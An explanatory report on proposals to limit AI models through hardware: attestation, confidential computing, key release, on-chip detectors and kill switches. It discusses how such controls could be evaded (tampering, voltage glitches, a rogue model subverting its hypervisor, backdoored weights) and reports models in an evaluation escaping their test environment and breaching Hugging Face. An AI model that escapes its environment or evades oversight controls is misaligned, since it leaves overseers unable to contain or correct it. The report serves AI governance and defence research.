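# Hardware-enforced limits on what an AI model may compute: the proposals and the evidence

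## The idea, its parts and the argument behind it

Hardware-enforced scope restriction is a proposed way to limit an AI model to work its operators have authorised. A scope restriction is any enforced limit on what a model may run, reach or work on. Most such limits today are implemented in software, through training that teaches a model to refuse some requests, filters that check its inputs and outputs, and operating system permissions. The hardware proposals would move some of this enforcement into the accelerator, the chip that performs the model's arithmetic, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU).

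The most ambitious version of the idea would have the chip restrict a model to a permitted subject or task, called the authorised domain. Computation directed at anything else is out-of-scope reasoning, whether or not it shows in the output. For example, a firm might deploy a model for tax law, and the chip would halt it once its computation turned to making a nerve agent, even if the text so far was still about tax. No published work describes a finished chip that does this. Engineers have built or simulated several of the pieces, but these are at very different stages, so it helps to examine them separately before judging the whole idea.

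### How a language model runs on an accelerator

A language model is a large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an ID number. *Sangam* (2025), a paper on an accelerator design, describes the steps. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token ID and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. It then turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software uses the probabilities defined by these scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the particular input, while the weights stay the same from one request to the next.

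The weights of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review by Patel and Singh (2026). A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory cannot hold that, so operators split such a model across several chips, and no single chip handles all of its computation. Each chip also has a far smaller memory right beside its arithmetic units, which *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) describes as a scratchpad for weights, activations and partial results. Because this memory is so small, the chip keeps streaming weights in from its main memory. By the older estimates that Patel and Singh use, fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, compared with a few picojoules for one arithmetic operation.

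Running a trained model is called inference, and it has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. Each weight it fetches serves many tokens at once, so the speed of the arithmetic is the limit. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time and fetches the weights again for each token. For the 140-gigabyte model, a memory system delivering 3.5 terabytes a second could give a single user at most 25 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) confirmed the split by measurement. Decode took most of the time when prompts were short, and prefill took longer than decode once prompts passed a certain length.

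Prefill also leaves something behind in memory. For every token, each layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that later steps need not recompute them. For one request at 16 bits, this key-value cache takes up

2 × L × h × d × n × 2 bytes,

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads in each layer, d the width of a head and n the number of tokens. The first 2 counts keys and values, and the last is the two bytes that each number occupies. Patel and Singh's figures for the same Llama model are 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at about 128,000.

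All these quantities depend on the model and the length of the text, and hardly at all on the topic. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, a question about baking and an equally long question about nerve agents cause nearly the same memory traffic and the same number of multiplications. The activation values differ, as do small side effects such as power draw. A mixture-of-experts model is a partial exception, because it sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Mixtral 8×7B, in Patel and Singh's table, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for any one token, and the choice of experts varies with the input. A chip designed to react to subject matter would have to rely on these differences.

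### Driver, firmware and circuit

An application controls an NVIDIA GPU's circuits indirectly, through layers of software. It calls a user-mode driver, which runs with the application's own privileges. A kernel-mode driver with the operating system's privileges manages the device, and below that, firmware runs on small processors inside the GPU. NVIDIA documents little of this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced it together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by instrumenting the open drivers, intercepting calls to the closed ones and reading patents.

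In one account of the H100, a data-centre GPU, the kernel-mode driver hands firmware to a security processor, which checks NVIDIA's digital signature before it lets the firmware start. The firmware then initialises the chip and manages its resources. Another small processor has sole access to an identity key that the manufacturer burned into the chip's fuses, which no software can rewrite. Anyone who controls the computer can replace the drivers, but they would have to defeat the signature check to run altered firmware.

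The word "hardware" in this literature covers all of these depths. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines its subject as policy tools that rest on functions embedded in the hardware, and it includes tools that need only new firmware or drivers. Two proposals that are both called "hardware" can take an attacker very different amounts of work to defeat.

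### Why enforce below the software

The usual argument for hardware limits starts from the weaknesses of software safeguards. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, observe that training and filtering restrict what a model says but not what it is capable of, and that attackers have repeatedly bypassed both. Permissions are a stronger safeguard, but a model working as an agent must be able to execute commands and change files to be useful, and it may be able to use those powers to alter the settings that constrain it. A human user who controls the machine can bypass safeguards even more easily, by deleting the filter.

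If the limit is built into the chip, an attacker has to breach hardware as well as software. Keep the Future Human, an essay arguing for limits on advanced AI, also makes this point. The argument assumes that chip manufacturing stays mostly secure from interference and that a model cannot change the hardware it runs on. Haiyue Ma's web page states both assumptions.

Both assumptions have critics. *Guillotine* (2025) proposes a hypervisor, a layer beneath the operating system that controls access to the machine. Its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, raises the possibility that a rogue model might study the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it and later subvert them. To address this, the paper proposes designing the processors, memory, network card and storage together with the hypervisor.

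Anyone who physically holds a chip can also try to tamper with it. Ansari (2026) surveys the engineering behind such proposals in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and sorts attackers into tiers. Companies dodging a rule would mostly look for logical flaws. Better-equipped groups could disturb a chip's voltage as it checks a licence, and a state could edit individual circuits. Circuit editing does not scale to thousands of chips, so Ansari worries more about a state planting a backdoor during design or manufacture. He suggests making tampering detectable rather than trying to make it impossible.

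Moving down the stack has another drawback, unrelated to attackers. A filter in the application works on words, while a circuit handles numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced them. Ma and Forzani tabulate the existing layers of defence and class only application software's control as "semantic". The hardware layers in their table offer a fixed cap on capability, an all-or-nothing shutdown or a gradual slowdown. The lack of semantic control hardly matters for a rule about how much a model may compute, but it is the main difficulty for a rule about which subjects the model may work on.

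### Five things a restriction can be about

Proposals for hardware limits often sound alike while restricting quite different things.

The simplest limit is on which models a chip may run. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a catalogue of ways to police an international halt on AI research, Scher (2026) considers allowing chips to run only models on an approved list. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* describes a related proof of concept with the startup Mithril Security, in which secure hardware would provide cryptographic guarantees about how a model is deployed.

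A restriction can also limit how much a model computes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a second processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure on the AI chip, that could cap the total computation used for training. Other restrictions limit which files and devices a model can reach. In *Guillotine*, the model interacts with the outside world only through the hypervisor's interface.

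A finer restriction would control which parameters a model can use. If training could gather the weights responsible for one capability into a single region of memory, hardware could lock that region while the rest of the model kept working. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are already physically separated in this way, but an expert may not correspond to a subject a person would recognise.

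The last kind of limit is on the subject a model works on. Scher's version would use software classifiers to read the content of all inference on monitored chips (prompts, tool use and outputs) and look for forbidden research. Scher also considers judging a chip's work from physical traces such as power draw and memory bandwidth. That might work if the rule only banned training, but he expects it to be much harder for most realistic definitions of forbidden research.

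One kind of restriction is a poor substitute for another. An approved model that stays within its computing budget and has no network access can still work on a nerve agent if its weights contain the chemistry. The approved list comes closest to a substitute, since a regulator could admit only models incapable of the forbidden subject, but certifying that incapability is difficult. Scher lists the available methods (filtering the training data, removing knowledge afterwards, training the model to refuse, and testing for the capability) and judges that all have serious robustness problems. He adds that the closest precedent, copy protection on digital media, has a poor record.

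### A rule, a detector and a stopping mechanism

Any automatic restriction that reacts to what a model does needs three parts: a rule that defines what is permitted, a detector that uses some measurement to determine whether the model has broken the rule, and a mechanism that halts or slows the chip. For a cap on computation, the detector follows almost directly from the rule, because the rule is a number of operations and the detector is a counter. A rule about which subjects a model may work on starts out in human language, so the detector has to connect that language to measurements of a running network.

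*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that has all three parts but enforces a different rule. It is meant to catch attackers who corrupt a model by flipping bits of its weights in memory. Hardware counters, circuits that record statistics of a running computation, track quantities such as the share of near-zero activations in each layer. A small classifier compares these quantities with a stored profile of the intact model, and if it raises an alarm, the system can halt the affected block of the chip.

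This resembles the full idea in outline, but detecting a corrupted model is a different task from detecting a change of topic. A corrupted model departs from its own normal behaviour, which the profile records. A sound model that switches from tax law to toxicology may be working exactly as its makers trained it to, so the detector would have to recognise the topic itself.

Stopping mechanisms are also commonly proposed on their own. In the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designs a circuit that disables or slows a GPU on receiving an authenticated message from a trusted monitor outside the chip. The monitor determines when to send the message.

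### The argument in five premises

With the parts separated, the case for restricting a model's subject in hardware comes down to five claims.

1. People can define the authorised domain precisely enough to say, in most cases, whether a piece of work falls inside it.
2. The chip can establish which model and which other code it is running.
3. A model that leaves the domain produces some sign of this in its computation that a detector can pick up.
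4. The detector sits where neither the model nor its user can alter it.
5. The chip can stop the model in time, and at a cost that its owners can bear.

If all five claims hold, the chip can keep the model within its domain. If any one fails, the chip can't do this, though it may still be useful in other ways. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three.

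They depend on one another. How hard detection is depends on the definition, and Scher deliberately takes no position on where forbidden research begins. Detection also depends on knowing the model. A pattern of activations that represents "chemistry" in one network may represent nothing in another, and even for the simpler task of spotting damage, Rahaman and colleagues calibrate their thresholds separately for each model and each device. A user who could swap in an altered model would therefore defeat the detector without tampering with it. This is the reason for attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code and data it has loaded.

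The argument depends most on the claim about a detectable sign, and early hardware results give that claim little support. Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, built a monitor that checks eight simple statistics of a neural network as it runs. It caught harmful corruption of the weights. But at a false-positive rate (the share of permitted computations wrongly flagged) of 1%, it missed most inputs unlike the training data, which were the experiment's closest equivalent to leaving a domain. The network was an image classifier and the monitor used only eight statistics, so a richer detector on a language model could well do better. Still, the result shows that a monitor able to detect damage can fail to detect unfamiliar content.

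Keeping the detector out of reach, by contrast, favors a small one. Rahaman and colleagues argue that their monitor is easy to protect because it takes up only a few kilobytes inside the chip, away from the main memory where the weights are exposed. But they measured its accuracy with a larger group of classifiers running in software, and took the circuit requirements from a much smaller network meant for the chip. A detector that understands subject matter would probably need to be bigger than either, which would make it harder to protect and check. A model or user able to shape the model's activations would also have some control over the result without touching the detector, because the detector reads those activations.

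How quickly a model must be stopped depends on the use. Decoding has a natural stopping point after each token, while an agent must be stopped before it executes a command. Authenticating a stop message took about 1,376 clock cycles in Forzani's design, which is roughly a microsecond on a modern GPU, so circuit speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. The obstacle may instead be wrongly halted work, since a false-positive rate of 1% would interrupt 10,000 requests a day at a service that handled a million permitted ones.

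### How much of this exists

Ansari's survey gives the broadest view of how ready the parts are. It covers 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, of which seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates them from published work, using four grades. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" ones are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The table gives the ratings most relevant to scope restriction.

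| Mechanism | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers denying access; physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Telling AI training from other work by its power and bandwidth use | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion |
| Remote attestation and licensing built on existing commercial security hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation of AI workloads that would satisfy a regulator | Requires R&D |
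| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the chip and remote disablement | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Speculative |

The mechanisms available now work mostly through institutions and records, and on-chip mechanisms are not yet available. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms will take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years before enough chips carry them. Some ratings may already be slightly out of date. Writing in the same month, Forzani implemented and verified a kill switch at the level of circuit logic for two GPU designs. This is more than a paper proposal but well short of a product.

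None of the 20 mechanisms restricts a model by subject. The closest is workload classification, which has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures but does not identify what a model is learning or discussing. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. These counters exist for debugging and firmware can access them, but they measure the quantities that vary least with topic.

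*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests, as future work, licences that would allow a chip to run only particular weights or approved workloads. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) sketches a second layer of silicon, stacked on the AI chip, that would perform "semantic monitoring" among other functions. It would detect activity in regions of the chip that should be inactive during the current task. This assumes that different content occupies different parts of the chip, which is plausible for the paper's example of vision networks with specialised parts. But a dense language model uses all its weights for every token, so it has no such inactive regions.

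A short passage in Ma and Forzani's paper of July 2026 comes closest to stating the full idea. They write that one way to trigger their slowdown would be to classify the model's behaviour on the chip itself, so that the whole process stays in hardware with no outside interface to attack. They say that this relies on advances in interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers mean. They treat detection as a separate research problem and spend the rest of the paper on enforcement. But they chose a gradual slowdown with an unreliable detector in mind, because it lets the chip respond to a suspicion without anyone having to decide that the suspicion is correct.

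## Proving which model a chip is running

A detector calibrated for one model may be useless on another, so someone first has to establish which model is running. Chips already on sale can do much of this. They provide a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter unless the hardware's protections fail. The industry calls this confidential computing and sells it mainly for privacy. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere offers businesses a service meant to hide their prompts from both the cloud provider and Cohere itself. The governance proposals use the same technology to show an outsider what a machine is running.

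### From a key in the silicon to a signed report

The method relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a number of fixed length, often 256 bits, that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash. When a machine hashes a piece of software as it loads, engineers call the result a measurement.

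On NVIDIA's H100, the process starts from the identity key burned into the chip. NVIDIA certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU. The certificate is part of a chain of five that ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip first runs code that nobody can change, then checks its firmware's signature and measures the firmware. It combines the burned-in secret with those measurements to derive another key, which it uses to sign reports, so different firmware would give a different signing key.

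A verifier, a program that acts for whoever wants the proof, checks the certificates and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of them. It then requests the attestation report, which contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

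The GPU's report covers only the GPU, so the verifier also needs a report from the CPU to establish which model is running. The CPU's trusted environment measures the software that the machine launches, including the serving program that will load the weights, and signs its own report. If the approved serving program checks the hash of the weights before using them, evidence that the program is running is also evidence that it is using the approved weights. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, has a section on protecting weights with authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the encrypted file.

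On its own, this only produces evidence. It becomes a means of control when the model's owner ships the weights encrypted and keeps the key elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence. The protected area is a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others.

1. The owner builds and signs a software image, encrypts the weights, and gives a key service a policy on which hardware and software may receive the key.
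2. The machine's operator starts that image in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU attached.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
4. Software inside the virtual machine collects the CPU's and GPU's reports, bound to that number so that nobody can reuse an old report.
5. The verifier compares the reports with the policy, and rejects unexpected firmware, a changed image or a disabled security feature.
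6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key over a secure channel and the software decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

An operator who modifies the software can still start the machine, but the weights stay encrypted and the machine has nothing to run.

### What the CPU and the GPU each protect

Intel and AMD sell CPUs with protected areas of memory. Intel's SGX protects a single program, in an area called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The processor encrypts the protected memory, so an administrator who reads it from outside sees only scrambled data. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX for complex software. But TDX has a larger trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly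 for the guarantee to hold. It includes the entire guest operating system, whereas SGX can use a thin substitute for one.

An NVIDIA GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU to provide this protection, and the two encrypt the data that passes between them. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host computer from the GPU's protected memory and from most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading about four million register addresses on an H100. Around 8% returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, compared with 0.02% (1,042 addresses) with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what most of the control registers do, so outsiders can't easily judge whether those still readable pose a risk.

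Gu and colleagues also found that one command channel left most of its metadata unencrypted. A hostile host could use this to follow the driver's activity, and perhaps to interfere with it. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Papers disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the previous generation's H100 doesn't, but Blackwell does. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes the weights as encrypted in Blackwell's memory. But according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing model theft, both generations hold the weights unencrypted behind access controls, because encryption would slow down every memory access too much. If they work as intended, access controls are enough against an administrator working remotely, but the lack of encryption could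 matter if an attacker has physical possession of the chip.

Confidential mode helps to prove which model a chip is running, but it also hides much of the model's activity from outside observers, which makes it harder to detect what the model is working on. NVIDIA disables the GPU's profiling tools and fine-grained timers in this mode because they could leak information about protected data. This complicated Asad and Grunseid's measurements. A detector that needed such measurements would have the same problem unless it ran inside the protected area or in the chip's own firmware.

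The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. NVIDIA controls the root certificate, the reference values and the revocation service, and keeps much of the firmware closed. A valid report therefore means the GPU is in a state NVIDIA has approved. That should be enough for a company that wants to protect its product, but a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty might not want to rely on one company's signature.

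### The cost in speed

Chrapek and colleagues compared trusted environments with homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Homomorphic encryption can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation, which rules it out for language models. Trusted environments slow computation far less, although recent measurements of the slowdown vary.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a single rented H100. At a fixed rate of requests, users waited 22% longer for the first token from the smaller model with confidential computing on, and 28% longer from the larger one. Throughput fell by 15% and 17%. Wang and colleagues report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential throughput instead of the higher, unprotected one.

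Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran paired tests on a machine with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. The table lists their results alongside the others.

| Hardware and workload | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel CPU, SGX or TDX, Llama 2 inference | About 5–11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100, inference | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100 with TDX, inference at a fixed request rate | 15% and 17% | Wang and colleagues |
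| One B200, unmodified serving software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched serving software | Under 1% in most tests | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four or eight B200s, well-configured inference | About 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Most of the spread on the B200 came from software. In confidential mode, each command from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. One widely used serving program issued roughly 185 commands per decoding step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Bundling the commands removed most of this delay. Confidential mode also caused a large slowdown by making the GPU wait while each new token travelled back to the CPU. A patch let the GPU keep working during the transfer again.

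The GPU's arithmetic hardly slowed. Encrypting traffic between GPUs caused the remaining slowdown, which software can reduce but not eliminate. This slowdown was greatest for long prompts with short answers, and reached about 14% in a test with 256-token answers.

Wang and colleagues did not trace the source of their losses, so it's unclear whether similar patches would help on the H100. Neither group tested security. Asad and Grunseid assume the protection works, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

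Attestation itself seems to cause almost no slowdown, since it happens mainly when the system starts. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that adds end-to-end attestation, ran a Llama model on an H200 GPU as fast as an ordinary confidential virtual machine did. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a decisive objection to proving which model is running.

### Tying the weights to approved machines

Key release restricts where a particular set of weights can run, but the machines can still run other models. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early demonstration that the institute built with Mithril Security. In it, a custodian leases a valuable model to a borrower to run on the borrower's own computers. The custodian wants to keep the weights hidden, receive reliable figures on how much computing the borrower does, and have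 an off-switch that the borrower can't remove.

The partners packaged the model in an SGX enclave, building on BlindAI, an open-source system that the company Quarkslab had audited. They did not claim it was ready for use, because it ran on slow CPUs and still needed defences against certain hardware attacks. But they suggested that a country like the United States could one day lease advanced models to its allies this way.

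In a follow-up project, *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024), Aguirre and Millet demonstrate how secure hardware can produce a "Secure AI Bill of Materials", a record that lets others verify where a model came from. Such a record could be more useful for restricting subjects than proof of identity alone. A regulator who could verify that a model's training data contained no toxicology would have some evidence about what the model can do. That evidence would not be conclusive, because a model can infer facts that were not in its training data, and a user can supply missing facts in a prompt.

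The confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a more recent scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, as a developer preview in September 2026. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the measurements of the serving software that may run them. Both the model's builder and its custodian sign it. A key broker then follows much the same sequence as in NVIDIA's description. It also encrypts the model key so that only the environment that supplied the evidence can decrypt it, which prevents a machine from getting a usable key by passing on another machine's valid report.

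The Weight Custody Manifest also requires the serving software to regularly renew its authorisation, as with a run-time licence. If the authorisation lapses, the software must stop serving and wipe the key. Siddique points out that the reference code can't by itself guarantee that the key has been erased from a production machine's memory.

According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE says it carried out the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Its public tests cover much less. All 91 pass, but they check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs.

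The public demonstration is similarly limited, running the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder for the model key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement but not for a changed one. This gives good reason to believe the program decides correctly when the evidence it receives is genuine. Anyone relying on the scheme would still have to test it on the machines they plan to use.

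Attackers with physical access have broken current trusted hardware, and a verifier can't tell a genuine signature from one made with a stolen key. A report from a chip in an adversary's hands is therefore much weaker evidence than one from a chip in a guarded data centre. Manufacturers don't promise protection against these attacks. For example, the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which Gu and colleagues describe as difficult and likely to damage the chip.

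### Making the chip refuse everything else

Key release can't restrict a model whose weights are already public, because anyone can get a readable copy. For such models, the chip would have to refuse to run anything without approval. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes that a GPU load a model only if it comes with a certificate of compliance with a safety standard. The post compares this to the certificates websites use for encrypted connections.

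The comparison to web certificates is less encouraging than it sounds, because a basic certificate only shows that the holder controls a particular web address and lets the browser encrypt the connection. Fraudulent sites can get one too. The post acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe. It instead suggests certifying that the weights are the developer's originals, on the assumption that developers usually release models with reasonable safeguards. This would catch copies that someone had fine-tuned (trained further) to remove those safeguards. It would also block harmless fine-tuning by researchers and hobbyists, so the post suggests applying the rule only to very capable models.

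The post would put the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. A software check is easier to deploy than a new circuit but also easier to replace, so a commenter would prefer to build it into the chip, as Apple does to keep unapproved software off its phones. The commenter adds that Apple's protection has had many years of testing and NVIDIA's much less. The post's writer built a proof of concept on AMD's trusted environment, and thinks the bigger obstacle is commercial, because NVIDIA has little reason to sell chips that run fewer models.

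The post also doesn't address a technical difficulty. A GPU receives blocks of numbers and small programs that operate on them, with nothing to label them as a model, and a weather simulation can use much the same arithmetic. To keep out uncertified models, the chip would have to either recognise a neural network from its computation or refuse every program without a certificate. The second option is practical on a phone, where most software comes from an app store that reviews it, but it would be a serious burden on a research GPU whose users write new code every day.

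Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggest a much stricter test in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their "provably compliant hardware" would run code only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. Such a proof may be very hard to find, but checking it is mechanical, so the checker can be small and nobody needs to trust the person or AI that found the proof.

Unlike the other proposals here, this one would certify what a program does, to the extent that the specification describes it. For ordinary software, a specification can be exact, such as "This program never writes outside its assigned memory." No one has yet defined "This model never helps anyone make a nerve agent" that precisely, and the proof would have to cover everything that billions of weights could do with any input. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI can extract what a neural network has learned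 and rewrite it as conventional code, which would be easier to verify. Someone would still have to specify the forbidden subject.

### One approved model, four uses

An example shows the limits of checking a model's identity. Suppose a regulator approves a model for work on tax law and records the hash of its weights. A chip, or a key service acting for it, allows a model to run only if its hash matches the recorded one. The table shows what happens in four cases.

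| What the operator does | Does the hash match? | Result | What the rule intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the approved model about tax | Yes | Runs | Run |
| Fine-tunes a copy on toxicology | No | Refused | Refuse |
| Fine-tunes a copy on this year's tax changes | No | Refused | Run |
| Asks the approved model how to make a nerve agent | Yes | Runs | Refuse |

The check is right in the first two cases and wrong in the last two. Refusing the updated tax model is an inconvenience that the regulator could fix by approving the new version. The last error is more fundamental, because the check computes a hash of the model's weights and doesn't use the prompt at all. It therefore gives the same result for the tax question and the nerve-agent question, and a longer hash or a more secure chip would not change that.

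If the regulator approves only models that cannot work on the forbidden subject, the restriction depends on the tests done before approval. The hash shows only that the operator is running the model that passed those tests. This is still valuable, because a developer could otherwise submit one model for testing and deploy another.

A hash of the weights file may not cover the whole model. Operators often customise a model with an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes the model's behaviour but leaves the original file untouched, so the hash would still match. The attested serving software would therefore have to reject unapproved adapters or include them in the measurement. The same applies to standing instructions and any tools the model can call.

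Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. The hash immediately exposes even a change this small if someone makes it after approval, but it will match every time if the backdoor is already there when the regulator signs.

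The same article covers guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which advises companies to verify where a model came from before testing how it behaves. According to the guidance, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Signatures and attestation identify a model and its software, but they don't establish how either will behave, so behaviour has to be judged by other means. Siddique similarly warns that if approved serving software has a function that exports the weights, it still has that function after attestation.

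### Attesting a filter with the weights

Supporters of attestation have a good reply to the nerve-agent case, which is that the approved software image can include a filter that reads every prompt and answer. If the operator deletes the filter, the image's measurement changes and the key service withholds the key to the weights. The nerve-agent question then gets an answer only if the filter fails to catch it.

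OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a common format for hardware-backed records of which software ran, which policies governed it and which tools an AI agent used. The company argues that having the weights and controlling the machine doesn't prove that an approved model ran unmodified or that the required policies applied. To show why records matter, it cites an incident at OpenAI. Models in a cybersecurity evaluation, running with some safeguards deliberately reduced, found an unexpected way out of their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

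A signed record could have helped investigators establish which controls were active, but it would not by itself have closed a route that nobody had anticipated. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar limit of the company's confidential containers, which don't protect against vulnerabilities in the application they enclose. A flawed filter is still flawed when it runs in a trusted environment. Adding the filter also enlarges the trusted computing base, so the regulator has more code to check before approving the image.

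If a model's weights are public, a user can download them and run them without the filter on another machine, unless that machine's chip also blocks uncertified software. The arrangement works best when the developer has kept the weights secret and releases them only in encrypted form.

Within that limit, the approved image could contain a probe as well as a text filter. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts a property of what the model is processing. Because it would run inside the protected environment, it would have access to activations that confidential mode hides from everyone else. The chip would only have to confirm that the approved probe was running, so the quality of the restriction would depend on the probe. The hardware would still sign a valid report if the probe missed one forbidden request in ten.

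## Stopping or slowing a chip

If a probe in the approved software catches a forbidden request, the serving program can end the request itself, and that is enough if the software is sound. A hardware stop matters when someone has replaced the software or when the model can interfere with it.

The simplest hardware stop is to cut the power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce international AI agreements, treats this as the fallback when monitoring leaves doubt about what the chips are doing. Cutting the power works on any chip, and an operator can shut down a whole data centre from a single point. But it requires a willing person at the site and stops everything in the building. Several researchers have therefore proposed putting the stop inside or beside the chip.

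### An allowance that runs out

A chip's owner controls its network cable and can therefore block a remote stop signal. A stolen chip in a shielded room will never receive one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, instead proposes that a chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission, a design engineers call a deadman's switch.

Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block performs a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing a packet of data. It also keeps a counter called the usage allowance.

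1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
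5. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block stops performing its operation, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, so even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about one in 10²⁵. The block stores only a public key, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

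Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The main defence is the number of blocks, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the operations they perform. A well-timed voltage glitch might make one block skip its check, but it's unlikely to work on thousands at once. A focused ion beam can rewire a circuit, but the most common machines are too coarse for the small features of current AI chips.

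So far this is a design on paper. Petrie estimates the size from published circuits and doesn't report building or simulating a block. Petrie warns that so many blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a flaw in them could halt legitimate work.

The design also targets misuse on a larger scale than matters for scope restriction. Its main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, about the scale of a secret training project. Someone who only wants to run a finished model needs a handful of chips, and might be able to carry out a slow, expensive attack on each.

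A licence of this kind permits a certain amount of computation, and the counter falls at the same rate whatever the model is working on. Petrie suggests that future licences could cover only particular weights or workloads, but the paper doesn't explain how a block would check them. A block that routes packets handles a few bits at a time and can't identify the model they belong to. Some other part of the chip would have to identify the model through attestation and pass the result to the blocks. Like any check of a model's identity, such a licence would still not take the prompt into account.

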